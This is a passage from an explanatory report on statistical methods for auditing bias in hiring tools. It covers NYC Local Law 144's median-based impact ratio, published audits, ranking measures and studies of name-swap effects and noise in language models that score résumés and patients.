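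An auditor who controls the sample can get a more precise estimate by planning the subgroup sizes. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance on choosing these sizes for yes/no classifiers. To compare two groups' mean scores when the variances are equal, an auditor who can sample 1,000 people in total should take 500 from each group, even if one group makes up only 3% of applicants. A random sample would include about 30 people from that group, and the standard error of d would be almost three times as large.

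When no more people are available, an auditor can use information from other groups. Empirical Bayes methods estimate how much gaps typically vary and pull the noisiest estimates towards the average. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) applies these methods to scoring algorithms and reports that its test is robust to small samples. However, pooling may make a small group with an unusually large gap appear closer to the other groups than it is.

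## Which statistics suit cut-offs, shortlists and rankings?

Employers usually use only part of the distribution of scores. They might interview everyone above a pass mark, interview the 50 highest scorers, or read down a ranked list until they have found enough good candidates. An auditor who knows which method an employer uses can choose a statistic that measures the same part of the distribution.

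### The impact ratio at every pass rate

If an employer interviews the 50 highest scorers, the 50th-highest score is the cut-off and the shortlist is the tail above it. A group's share of the shortlist is therefore a tail statistic. It depends only on the sizes of the two groups and on the tail ratio at that score, which is group B's pass rate divided by group A's:

A's share of the shortlist = 1 / (1 + tail ratio × size of B / size of A).

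In the combined case, with groups of equal size, the tail ratio for the top 2% of applicants is about 2.5, so group A gets 28% of the places.

The impact ratio makes the same comparison but puts the higher pass rate in the denominator. Calculating it at every pass rate, from everyone passing to almost nobody passing, gives an impact-ratio curve. These are some points on the curve for the worked cases, again with equal groups. Each figure is the impact ratio of whichever group passes less often:

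| Share of all applicants who pass | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

As earlier sections showed, the same tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and fail it at another. It fails when fewer than about 32% of applicants pass in the shift case, and fewer than about 9% in the spread case.

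The curve can understate a disparity at the other end, where a tool rejects only the weakest applicants. Suppose it rejects 1% of group A and 4% of group B. The pass rates are 99% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.97, close to parity. Yet with 10,000 applicants in each group, the tool rejects 100 people from A and 400 from B. Even if everyone in group A passed, the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule until it rejected more than 20% of group B.

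Dividing the rejection rates instead gives a ratio of 4, but that method fails when almost everyone is rejected. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other pass, the rejection rates are 98% and 96%, and their ratio is also close to 1. An auditor should compare the rates of the rarer outcome, which is passing for a selective shortlist and failing for a minimum standard.

### How New York City chose a statistic

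New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Under the law, the auditor of a tool that selects people compares selection rates between groups, as in the ordinary impact ratio. A tool that only scores people has no selection rate, so the city had to define one.

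The first draft, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), divided each group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group. In the draft's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Hispanic women average 47 and white men 86, for a ratio of 0.55.

A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 200 points to everybody's score, the averages would be 247 and 286 and the ratio would be 0.86, although nobody's rank would have changed. The ratio can also look mild when the gap is very large. Suppose both groups' scores are normal with a standard deviation of 10, and the averages are 50 and 60. The standardized mean difference (d) is 1, well above Cohen's threshold for a large effect, but the ratio of averages is 0.83, which would satisfy a four-fifths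 test. If the groups are the same size, 31% of the first group and 69% of the second score above the overall median, and the ratio of those percentages is 0.45.

The department revised this calculation in its second draft, after comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the whole sample's median. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. The city's code, *The Rules of the City of New York*, requires auditors to repeat the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

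The median is better than the average because it depends only on ranks, so a vendor cannot change the result by renumbering the scale. But it covers only the point on the impact-ratio curve where half of the applicants pass. The hiring tool in the first section has a ratio of exactly 1 there, yet its top 2% contains about ten people from group B for every one from group A.

Tied scores also cause difficulty, because the rule counts only people *above* the median. Suppose a language model gives a 9 or 10 to 20% of group A and 30% of group B, and an 8 to another 50% of A and 42% of B. The median is 8. The impact ratio is 0.67 if only people above the median are counted, and 0.97 if people at the median are included. Neither method is wrong in principle, but an employer who interviews everyone who scores 8 or higher needs the second.

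The rule's example also shows that an impact ratio can be based on very few people. Of its 168 applicants, 12 are Asian women, and 3 of them score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 0.33. If every applicant had an even chance of scoring above the median, a group of 12 would have 3 or fewer above it about 7% of the time, and the example has 14 groups of this kind. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

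The city sets no minimum for the impact ratio. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The median against the whole curve

Filippi and colleagues criticized both versions of the rule before the city finished writing it. One of their examples, mentioned in the first section, has groups that differ only in spread. In another, everyone in group A scores around 50, while half of group B scores around 20 and the other half around 80. The two groups have equal means and medians, so both of the city's ratios are 1. But a high cut-off admits only people from group B, and a low one rejects only people from group B.

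In another example, the groups differ only above the median. Half of each group scores around 30. The other half scores around 70 in group A and around 80 in group B. The ratio of averages is 50 to 55, or 0.91, and the ratio at the median is close to 1. But if the upper scores cluster tightly around 70 and 80, the top quarter of all applicants comes entirely from group B.

Filippi and colleagues propose two ways of summarizing the impact-ratio curve. One is the average ratio over all pass rates, which they call AucDI. The other, PfDI, is the share of pass rates at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They suggest 0.8 as a provisional threshold for both. Applied to group A in the worked cases, with all pass rates weighted equally, their measures give the second and third rows of this table:

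| Measure | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the median | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Average ratio, all pass rates | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Share of pass rates with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Average ratio, pass rates from 1% to 10% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

An auditor using the average over all pass rates would flag none of the three cases, not even the combined case, where group A is well under half as likely as group B to reach the top 2%. An auditor using PfDI would flag the shift and combined cases but not the spread case. The problem is equal weighting, which assumes that a 98% pass rate is as likely as a 2% pass rate, and the ratio is always near 1 when almost everyone passes. Filippi and colleagues allow for unequal weights and say that good ones can greatly improve the measures. The last row supports this, since an auditor who knows only that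 a tool's users select between 1% and 10% of applicants would flag every case.

They also tested the measures on real scores. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, and it passed everyone who reached 50. Filippi and colleagues had the scores of 77,460 candidates whose gender and ethnicity they knew. Ten models and two characteristics made 20 settings, and they checked in each whether the median and the company's real cut-off gave the same answer under the four-fifths rule. The two disagreed in four settings, all of them involving ethnicity:

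| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

In three of the four cases, the ratio fell below 0.8 only at the real cut-off. This is moderate evidence against the median. For models 1 and 2, the ratio at the median is within about 0.001 of the threshold, so a few more candidates could have changed the result. But the median is more likely to agree with a pass mark in the middle of the scale, and an employer with a much higher pass mark might find more disagreements. The ratio of averages did worse than the median. For model 3, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off, but their ratio of averages was 0.84.

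Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out audits under this law, so they have a commercial interest in more elaborate auditing. They accept that when the cut-off is known, as it was here, an auditor should just compare pass rates at that cut-off. Their measures are for tools with an unknown cut-off or none.

### What published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women.

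Chance could account for part of that 53%, because an audit can contain more than a dozen groups, some of them tiny, and the lowest of many noisy ratios will often be low. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each breakdown of a tool's results separately, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 audit reports, which they cite, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures are compatible because a tool can have many groups near parity and one far from it. How common disparities appear therefore depends on whether a percentage refers to ratios, breakdowns or whole audits.

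Missing data may matter more than the choice of statistic. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s passed, and x other applicants are of unknown race, the group's true pass rate could be anywhere from

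s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of whom passed, and another 100 applicants' group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its pass rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. If they had the same racial mix as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

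The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, which may hire for different jobs and use different pass marks. Gerchick and colleagues call the sample median "unrealistic" for this reason and recommend measuring disparities at all points of the distribution.

Pooling scores across jobs can create a gap as well as hide one. Suppose a warehouse and an office use the same tool and have 1,000 applicants each. The warehouse applicants all score below 60 and the office applicants all score above it. Women make up 60% of the warehouse applicants and 40% of the office applicants. The pooled median is 60, so 40% of women and 60% of men score above it, and the impact ratio is 0.67. It would be 0.67 even if men and women had identical scores within each job. An auditor can avoid this by calculating a separate median for each job.

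Other problems came from the data rather than the formula. About one in six audit reports used artificial "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too little real data. At least one auditor generated scores with a random-number function, so those scores could not reveal a disparity in the tool's own scores.

The city was slow to notice such failings. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, who in December 2025 called the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75% of them. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's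 recommendations.

The law remains in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement could lead to more complete audits, but the rules would still not require an audit to measure a scoring tool anywhere except at the median.

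### Comparing language models at the median

Researchers have adopted the city's statistic to compare models. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave nine large language models about 10,000 real pairs of a résumé and a job, with names and other personal details removed. Each model scored how well the résumé fitted the job. They gave the same pairs to Match Score, a specialized hiring model, and calculated each group's scoring rate from the median. These are the lowest impact ratios for Match Score and four of the language models:

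| Model | By sex | By race | By race and sex together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Deepseek R1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

By race, eight of the nine language models had at least one ratio below 0.8, the exception being Deepseek R1. By race and sex together, all nine did. Match Score also predicted more accurately which candidates had succeeded, for instance by getting an interview or an offer.

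All the researchers work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score, and they took the résumés from the company's bias audit. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before choosing whom to interview, the accuracy comparison would favour it. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current models.

The statistic warrants as much caution as the authorship. GPT-4o's scoring rates were about 68% for both men and women, but at most half of a sample can score above its own median. Anzenberg and colleagues evidently also counted the many people who scored exactly at the median. Each model's ratio therefore comes from a different point on its impact-ratio curve, depending on how many applicants scored exactly at the median.

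The impact ratio can make one model look fairer than another even when the gaps between groups are almost the same size. With both GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Asian applicants had the highest scoring rate and Native American applicants had the lowest. The rates were 77% and 59% with GPT-4o and 66% and 46% with Llama 4 Maverick, so the impact ratios were 0.77 and 0.70. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these rates would correspond to a d of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o's ratio is higher mostly because more of its applicants counted as passing.

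The ratios also depend on the comparison group. With GPT-4o, no racial group had a ratio below 0.87 when compared with white applicants instead of Asian applicants. The lowest ratio relative to Asian applicants, 0.77, has a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.85, which includes the threshold.

### Ranked lists

Some tools produce a ranked list, and the employer decides how far down to read. Filippi and colleagues point out that on a web page of results, the candidate in 100th place has almost no chance of selection. An auditor can measure disparity in a ranking in at least three ways.

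*Top-k representation* counts how many people from each group are in the first k places. It is a tail ratio with the cut-off at a rank instead of a score.

*Exposure* is the sum of the weights of the positions a group holds in a ranking, where each position is weighted by the attention it receives. With a weight of 1/position, the first position counts 1, the second 1/2 and the tenth 1/10. Another common weight, 1/log₂(position + 1), falls more slowly, from 1 at the first position to 0.29 at the tenth.

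*Pairwise comparison* estimates the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often each group's member ranks higher.

Suppose a tool ranks five people from group A and five from group B in the order

A B B B B B A A A A.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the top 1 | 1 | 0 |
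| Places in the top 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Exposure, weight 1/position | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Exposure, weight 1/log₂(position + 1) | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Pairs in which the group's member ranks higher | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Group A is ahead if the employer hires whoever ranks first, but far behind if the employer interviews five people. Exposure is nearly equal, and the weights determine which group is slightly ahead. Group A loses four out of five pairwise comparisons.

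The measures disagree because they respond differently when two neighbours swap places. If the people in first and second place swap, group A's exposure under the first set of weights falls from 1.48 to 0.98 and group B's rises from 1.45 to 1.95. The top-5 count stays the same, and group A loses one more pair. A swap between fifth and sixth place can change the top-5 count but barely affects exposure. Every such swap counts equally in the pairwise comparison, even one between ninth and tenth place, which few employers would notice.

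For this reason, pairwise comparison, like the standardized mean difference (d), shows no disparity in the spread case. Pairwise comparison suits a tool whose users look at the whole ranking, such as a manager who ranks all employees for pay rises. Top-k representation suits an employer who always interviews the same number of people. Exposure suits recruiters who stop reading at different points in the list.

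On a long list, the choice of weights can decide the result. The hiring tool in the first section ranks 20,000 applicants. Weights of 1/position give the first 400 places 63% of the attention, while the logarithmic weights give them about 4%. Group A has only about 35 of those places, so the first set of weights would produce a large gap in exposure and the second a small one. An auditor can estimate the weights from the tool's records of which profiles recruiters opened.

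Researchers have proposed many variants of these measures. Filippi and colleagues cite Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) on LinkedIn's talent search, Beutel and colleagues (2019) on pairwise comparisons, and *Comparing fair ranking metrics* (2020) by Raj, Wood and colleagues.

One short list is weak evidence by any of these measures. If a tool put these ten people in random order, one group or the other would rank higher in at least 20 of the 25 pairs about 15% of the time. An auditor should average the chosen measure over many searches and treat each search as one observation when calculating the standard error, because the places within a list depend on one another.

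## What have these statistics revealed in language models that assess people?

In several 2026 studies, changing the name on a document barely affected a language model's average output. The researchers then looked at extreme outputs, top scores, or how the model weighed each qualification, and found differences that the averages did not show. These differences are harder to attribute to group, because a language model can give the same document different scores on different runs.

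### Nearly a million résumé summaries

The most detailed evidence on extremes comes from *Bias in the Tails*, an April 2026 study by Huy Nghiem and three colleagues at the University of Maryland. It concerns a two-step process in which one language model summarizes a résumé and another judges the applicant from the summary.

Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 artificial résumés, most of them in five versions with different job tasks, and matched each with three real job postings. Every résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of male or female with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B) summarized each version twice, which produced 982,656 summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to stick to facts in the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant suited the job.

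The mean sentiment of the summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by less than 0.01 between name groups, and their mean length differed by less than one word. Some of these tiny differences were still statistically significant.

To study the extremes, they used an automatic classifier to score each final sentence from 0 to 1 for "agency", which is how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes the initiative. They then measured each model's tails in three steps:

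1. Compare two runs of the same résumé under the same name, and find the 95th percentile of the absolute differences. About 5% of same-name comparisons exceed this threshold.
2. Compare the same résumé under two different names, and count how often the difference exceeds the threshold.
3. Divide the share of name swaps above the threshold by the share of same-name comparisons above it.

A ratio of 1 means that changing the name produces extreme differences no more often than simply running the model again. For each model, these are the results for the pair of name groups with the highest ratio:

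| Model | Threshold | Ratio | Average change, same name | Average change, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.28 | 1.51 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 1.93 | 0.025 | 0.048 |

With Gemma, swapping an Asian man's name for a White woman's changed the agency score by more than the threshold in 9.6% of cases instead of 5%. These changes favoured the Asian man's name in 4.6% of cases and the White woman's in 5.0%, so they nearly cancelled out and the mean scores differed by only 0.001.

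The ratio is a poor basis for ranking models because it is relative to each model's own noise. GPT-4o-mini's sentences changed more on average under a name swap than those of the other three models, but its ratio is the lowest because they changed almost as much when the name stayed the same.

Some of the variation may also come from the classifier. In one example, Llama mentioned an applicant's "ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The classifier scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90, although many readers would see little difference between them. Testing whether such changes affect a judgment of the applicant is more informative.

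### Scores from a simulated hiring manager

Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The judge saw either the résumé with its name, the full summary, or only the summary's final sentence. The summaries almost never included the name, so there it could affect the score only through the wording. These are the results for summaries that Gemma wrote, with 5,000 sets of eight names in each row:

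| Judge | Document | Sets with any difference in score | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Name pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Final sentence | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Final sentence | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |

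The last column is based on an assumed pass mark of 6. If k of the eight versions pass, k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs of names contain one pass and one failure. For example, if seven versions pass and one fails, 7 of the 28 pairs (25%) have different decisions.

The gaps between group averages shrank while these individual differences grew. When GPT-4o-mini judged résumés, group averages differed by up to 0.17 points, with Black and Hispanic women's names highest and White men's lowest. When it judged only the final sentence, they differed by at most 0.04 points. An auditor who compared only group averages would conclude that the summaries had made the process fairer, even though gaps of 2 points or more between versions of the same applicant had become more than twice as common.

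Nghiem and colleagues compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. They write that no test was significant when GPT-4o-mini judged the final sentence. However, their results table shows that ratings of competence and agency differ at the 5% level for Gemma's sentences, though group membership explains at most 0.03% of the variation.

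A bigger concern is that the Kruskal–Wallis test ignores the pairing and treats all 40,000 scores as if they came from unrelated people, so large differences between résumés can hide a small but consistent difference between names. The results for full summaries suggest that this happened. If the scores were independent and the groups did not differ, the test statistic would average about 7, but all twelve values were below 2. A paired test would have been more sensitive, though with averages this close it could have detected only a tiny gap.

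### Changes that cancel

Group averages can converge while individual scores become less stable because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model scores four résumés, first under a name from group A and then under a name from group B:

| Résumé | Score under A's name | Score under B's name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

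Both groups receive a 4, a 5, a 7 and an 8. Because the two distributions are identical, the standardized mean difference and every distributional distance are 0, and the variance ratio and every tail ratio are 1. A larger sample or a more sophisticated comparison of the groups would not reveal a difference. Yet changing the name changes a person's score by 3 points on average. With a pass mark of 6, all four people would pass under one name and fail under the other.

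An auditor can detect this only by subtracting the two scores for the same document. The mean of these paired differences shows whether the model favours one group, and their standard deviation shows how much individual scores move. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the differences is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

Scores can change a lot even when their correlation is 0.9. On a 100-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 10, the differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, one résumé in twenty changes by about 9 points or more.

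Yes-or-no decisions can cancel in the same way. In the name-swap test by Gao and colleagues, some newer models changed more decisions than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but almost equally in both directions:

| Model | Only the White-named candidate accepted | Only the Black-named candidate accepted | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in percentage points (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 |
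| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted about 13% of candidates. Its impact ratio was about 0.99, but roughly 45% of its acceptances would have become rejections under the other name. Gemma 4 31B had a larger, statistically significant gap between groups but gave different decisions in a fifth as many pairs. An auditor would prefer gpt-oss-120b for equal treatment of groups and Gemma for consistent treatment of individuals.

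Gao and colleagues did not measure how often the models' decisions change when the name stays the same. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but that does not always make a model's output repeatable. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of language-model agents in medicine, one hosted model's outputs at temperature zero still differed in 2.3% of comparisons between identical runs.

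### Group disparity or plain unreliability?

Nghiem and colleagues use the term "symmetric instability" for changes that cancel out, and they regard it as a form of bias. They argue that a score that depends on the name violates counterfactual fairness, a 2017 standard under which a decision about someone should be the same as if that person had belonged to another group. They also cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's work on arbitrary algorithms to support the view that systematic arbitrary exclusion is harmful even when it favours no group.

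The same results could also mean that the scores are unreliable. If a disparity is a difference between groups, score changes that cancel out are not a disparity, and replacing a name may be one of many trivial edits that would change the score.

Much of Nghiem and colleagues' evidence supports this reading. In some cases, a name swap changed the final sentence's agency or subjectivity score by more than the threshold. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of these cases also had an extreme difference between two runs under the same name, compared with only about 20% of all cases. Large changes from name swaps therefore occurred mostly in cases that were already unstable. Even the remaining 12% to 28% may overstate the effect of names, because each case had 28 comparisons between names but only eight between runs, which gave name swaps more chances to produce an extreme difference.

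A company can use this overlap by running every résumé twice under the applicant's real name and sending those with very different results to a human reviewer. That would catch roughly three quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, without anyone recording applicants' race or sex.

GPT-4o-mini's summaries also point to unreliability. Swapping names added almost nothing to their ordinary variation between runs. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the final sentences instead of the résumés, gaps of 2 points or more rose from 6.1% to 13.7% of cases, nearly the same increase as with Gemma's summaries. The most likely explanation is that small changes in wording can move the score, whatever causes them.

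A run-to-run baseline for the judges' scores would help to settle this, but the study doesn't have one. Noise alone will spread eight scores out to some extent. If its standard deviation were half a point, the highest and lowest scores would be about 1.4 points apart on average.

Names affected the outputs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen beyond noise, but it is less clear that race caused the effect. Nghiem and colleagues found more extreme differences when they swapped names between races than between sexes within a race, and they attribute this to the demographic contrast. However, all the names for one race shared a surname, so a swap within a race changed only the first name, while a swap between races changed both names. Swapping one White full name for another with a different surname would have shown how much changing both names matters when race stays the same.

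Counting changed decisions is a weak way to find an effect of names, for a reason that *Instability Floors* sets out. Suppose random variation between runs means that a model accepts a candidate with probability p under one name and q under another. Two runs under different names disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under the same name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and the average of these is the "floor". A little algebra gives

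disagreement between names = floor + (p − q)².

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the floor is 49% and decisions differ between names 50% of the time. A 10-point gap in the chance of acceptance adds only one point to the rate of changed decisions, so a rate close to the floor does not show that the name is harmless.

*Instability Floors* recommends a signed paired test, which would detect a gap of this kind if it ran in the same direction for many candidates. For effects on individuals, it recommends running each case repeatedly. An auditor would need about 380 runs under each name to detect the 10-point gap for one candidate with 80% power.

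Averaging over repeated runs also helps to separate the two explanations, since it reduces random variation but leaves any real effect of the name. A persistent effect is more worrying because the same person could get a low score from every employer that uses the model, whereas someone with an unlucky random score might do better next time.

Instability can be a group disparity if one group's scores vary more from run to run, as in the earlier recruiter example. Gemma's tail ratio against the run-to-run baseline was 1.77 for Hispanic women's names and 1.60 for Black men's, so the groups were not quite equally exposed to extreme changes. But among the most unstable cases, no group scored highest or lowest disproportionately often.

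### Languages, hobbies and top scores

Removing names does not remove every sign of someone's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write one nameless résumé for each of 100 job descriptions in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, one version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin and a robotics club, and one for a Malay woman listed Malay and traditional dance. They made five versions for each of the eight groups, so each job had 41 résumés with the same qualifications, including the original.

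Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored the résumés from 1 to 100. When the models gave a score without an explanation, the average for each ethnicity and gender was within about 2.3% of the model's overall average, or less than 2 points if the overall average is 70.

Tan and colleagues also calculated each group's top-score rate, or how often its résumés matched the highest score for their job. Ideally, all 41 résumés would tie, and every group's rate would be 100%. The actual rate averaged about 30%, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 6.3 percentage points.

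Only the 6.3-point gap measures a disparity between groups. The shortfall from 100% also includes the effects of any irrelevant detail, such as the differences between five versions for the same group. It also depends on how finely a model grades, since a résumé one point below the maximum doesn't count as a top score. The top-score rate was 67% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 6.5% for GPT-5 mini, but a model that uses only a few different scores will produce many ties regardless of how it treats the groups.

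A gap in percentage points can mislead too. The gap was 8.5 points for Mistral Small and 3.6 for Qwen3 8B, whose average rate was only 11%. If the best and worst groups are equally far from the average, the impact ratio is about 0.88 for Mistral Small and 0.72 for Qwen, so Qwen has the larger relative disparity despite its smaller gap.

These differences tended to run in the same direction across models. When Tan and colleagues ranked the eight groups within each model by top-score rate, Chinese men had an average rank of 2.25 and Malay women 6.64. If the models shared no pattern, every group would average about 4.5, and agreement this strong would occur less than once in 100 million times.

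Some of the added details could be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club for an engineer, so Tan and colleagues ran a further test on four smaller models in which they changed only the languages. Each model compared the new version with the original résumé. The version that listed Mandarin won most often with all four models. The gap between the most and least successful languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but the preference for Mandarin is not necessarily unjustified, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer might still value the language.

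### Equal averages with different weights

A model can also give two groups the same average score while applying different standards to them. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on profiles of freelance software developers. They combined different levels of skill, experience, price, reputation, education and other features in every possible way, and gave each profile the name of a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini rated 10,800 profiles for each of 16 projects on a ten-point scale, for a total of 172,800 profile-project pairs. They ran each pair three times and averaged the scores. Only 2.5% of pairs received different scores across runs, so noise is a minor problem.

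On average, a woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, and neither effect was significant. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the standardized mean difference was below 0.002 in both cases.

Hoffmann and colleagues then used a regression that let each feature's effect differ by group. For a profile that matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. Too little experience lowered a European man's score by about 2.25 points, but it lowered the score of a man with an Arabic name by 0.071 points less, which put him 0.045 points ahead. Having no completed projects or badge lowered the score of a man with an Arabic name by an extra 0.068 points, which put him 0.094 points behind. Women lost more points than men for charging too little or lacking experience in the client's industry, but fewer for having only a bachelor's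 degree or too little overall experience. Hoffmann and colleagues mention only the harsher penalties in their conclusion, although they also found milder ones.

These differences cancel when every combination of features is equally common, but real applicant pools are not that balanced. Among experienced developers who are new to the platform, those with Arabic names would score slightly lower on average. The effect is small, since 0.094 points is about 0.07 standard deviations.

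Different weights can also create a difference in spread. If the penalty for inexperience is 3% smaller for one group, the part of that group's variance due to experience shrinks by about 6%. A larger penalty for a weak reputation increases the variance, so the variance ratio could also stay near 1. A regression like this one can reveal differences that cancel in both the mean and the variance, but only for features the auditor has measured.

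Gemini gave more weight to candidates' demographic characteristics when it compared profiles side by side than when it scored them separately.

### Pain ratings with a noise baseline

A November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), measured the models' own noise alongside the effects of race and sex. It had 17 models, in 24 configurations, rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and make decisions about opioids. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The descriptions either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. In their own six cases, Young and Matthews used two names per group to help separate a reaction to one unusual name from a reaction to the group. They compared every patient with a White man in the same case, using the same random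 seed.

None of the 1,386 comparisons across the 24 configurations was significant after correction for multiple testing. Young and Matthews also checked whether the data ruled out gaps large enough to matter. They ruled out a difference of more than one point in pain ratings in every comparison, and of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons on 50 cases written by clinicians. In a smaller study of four models and six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the opioid results.

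The choice of model and settings affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. The White male reference patient received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Such decisions can also vary a lot between repeated runs. Young and Matthews cite a medical agent that changed its answer about controlled substances in 17.9% of repeated runs, so a name swap could appear to change that many decisions even if the name had no effect.

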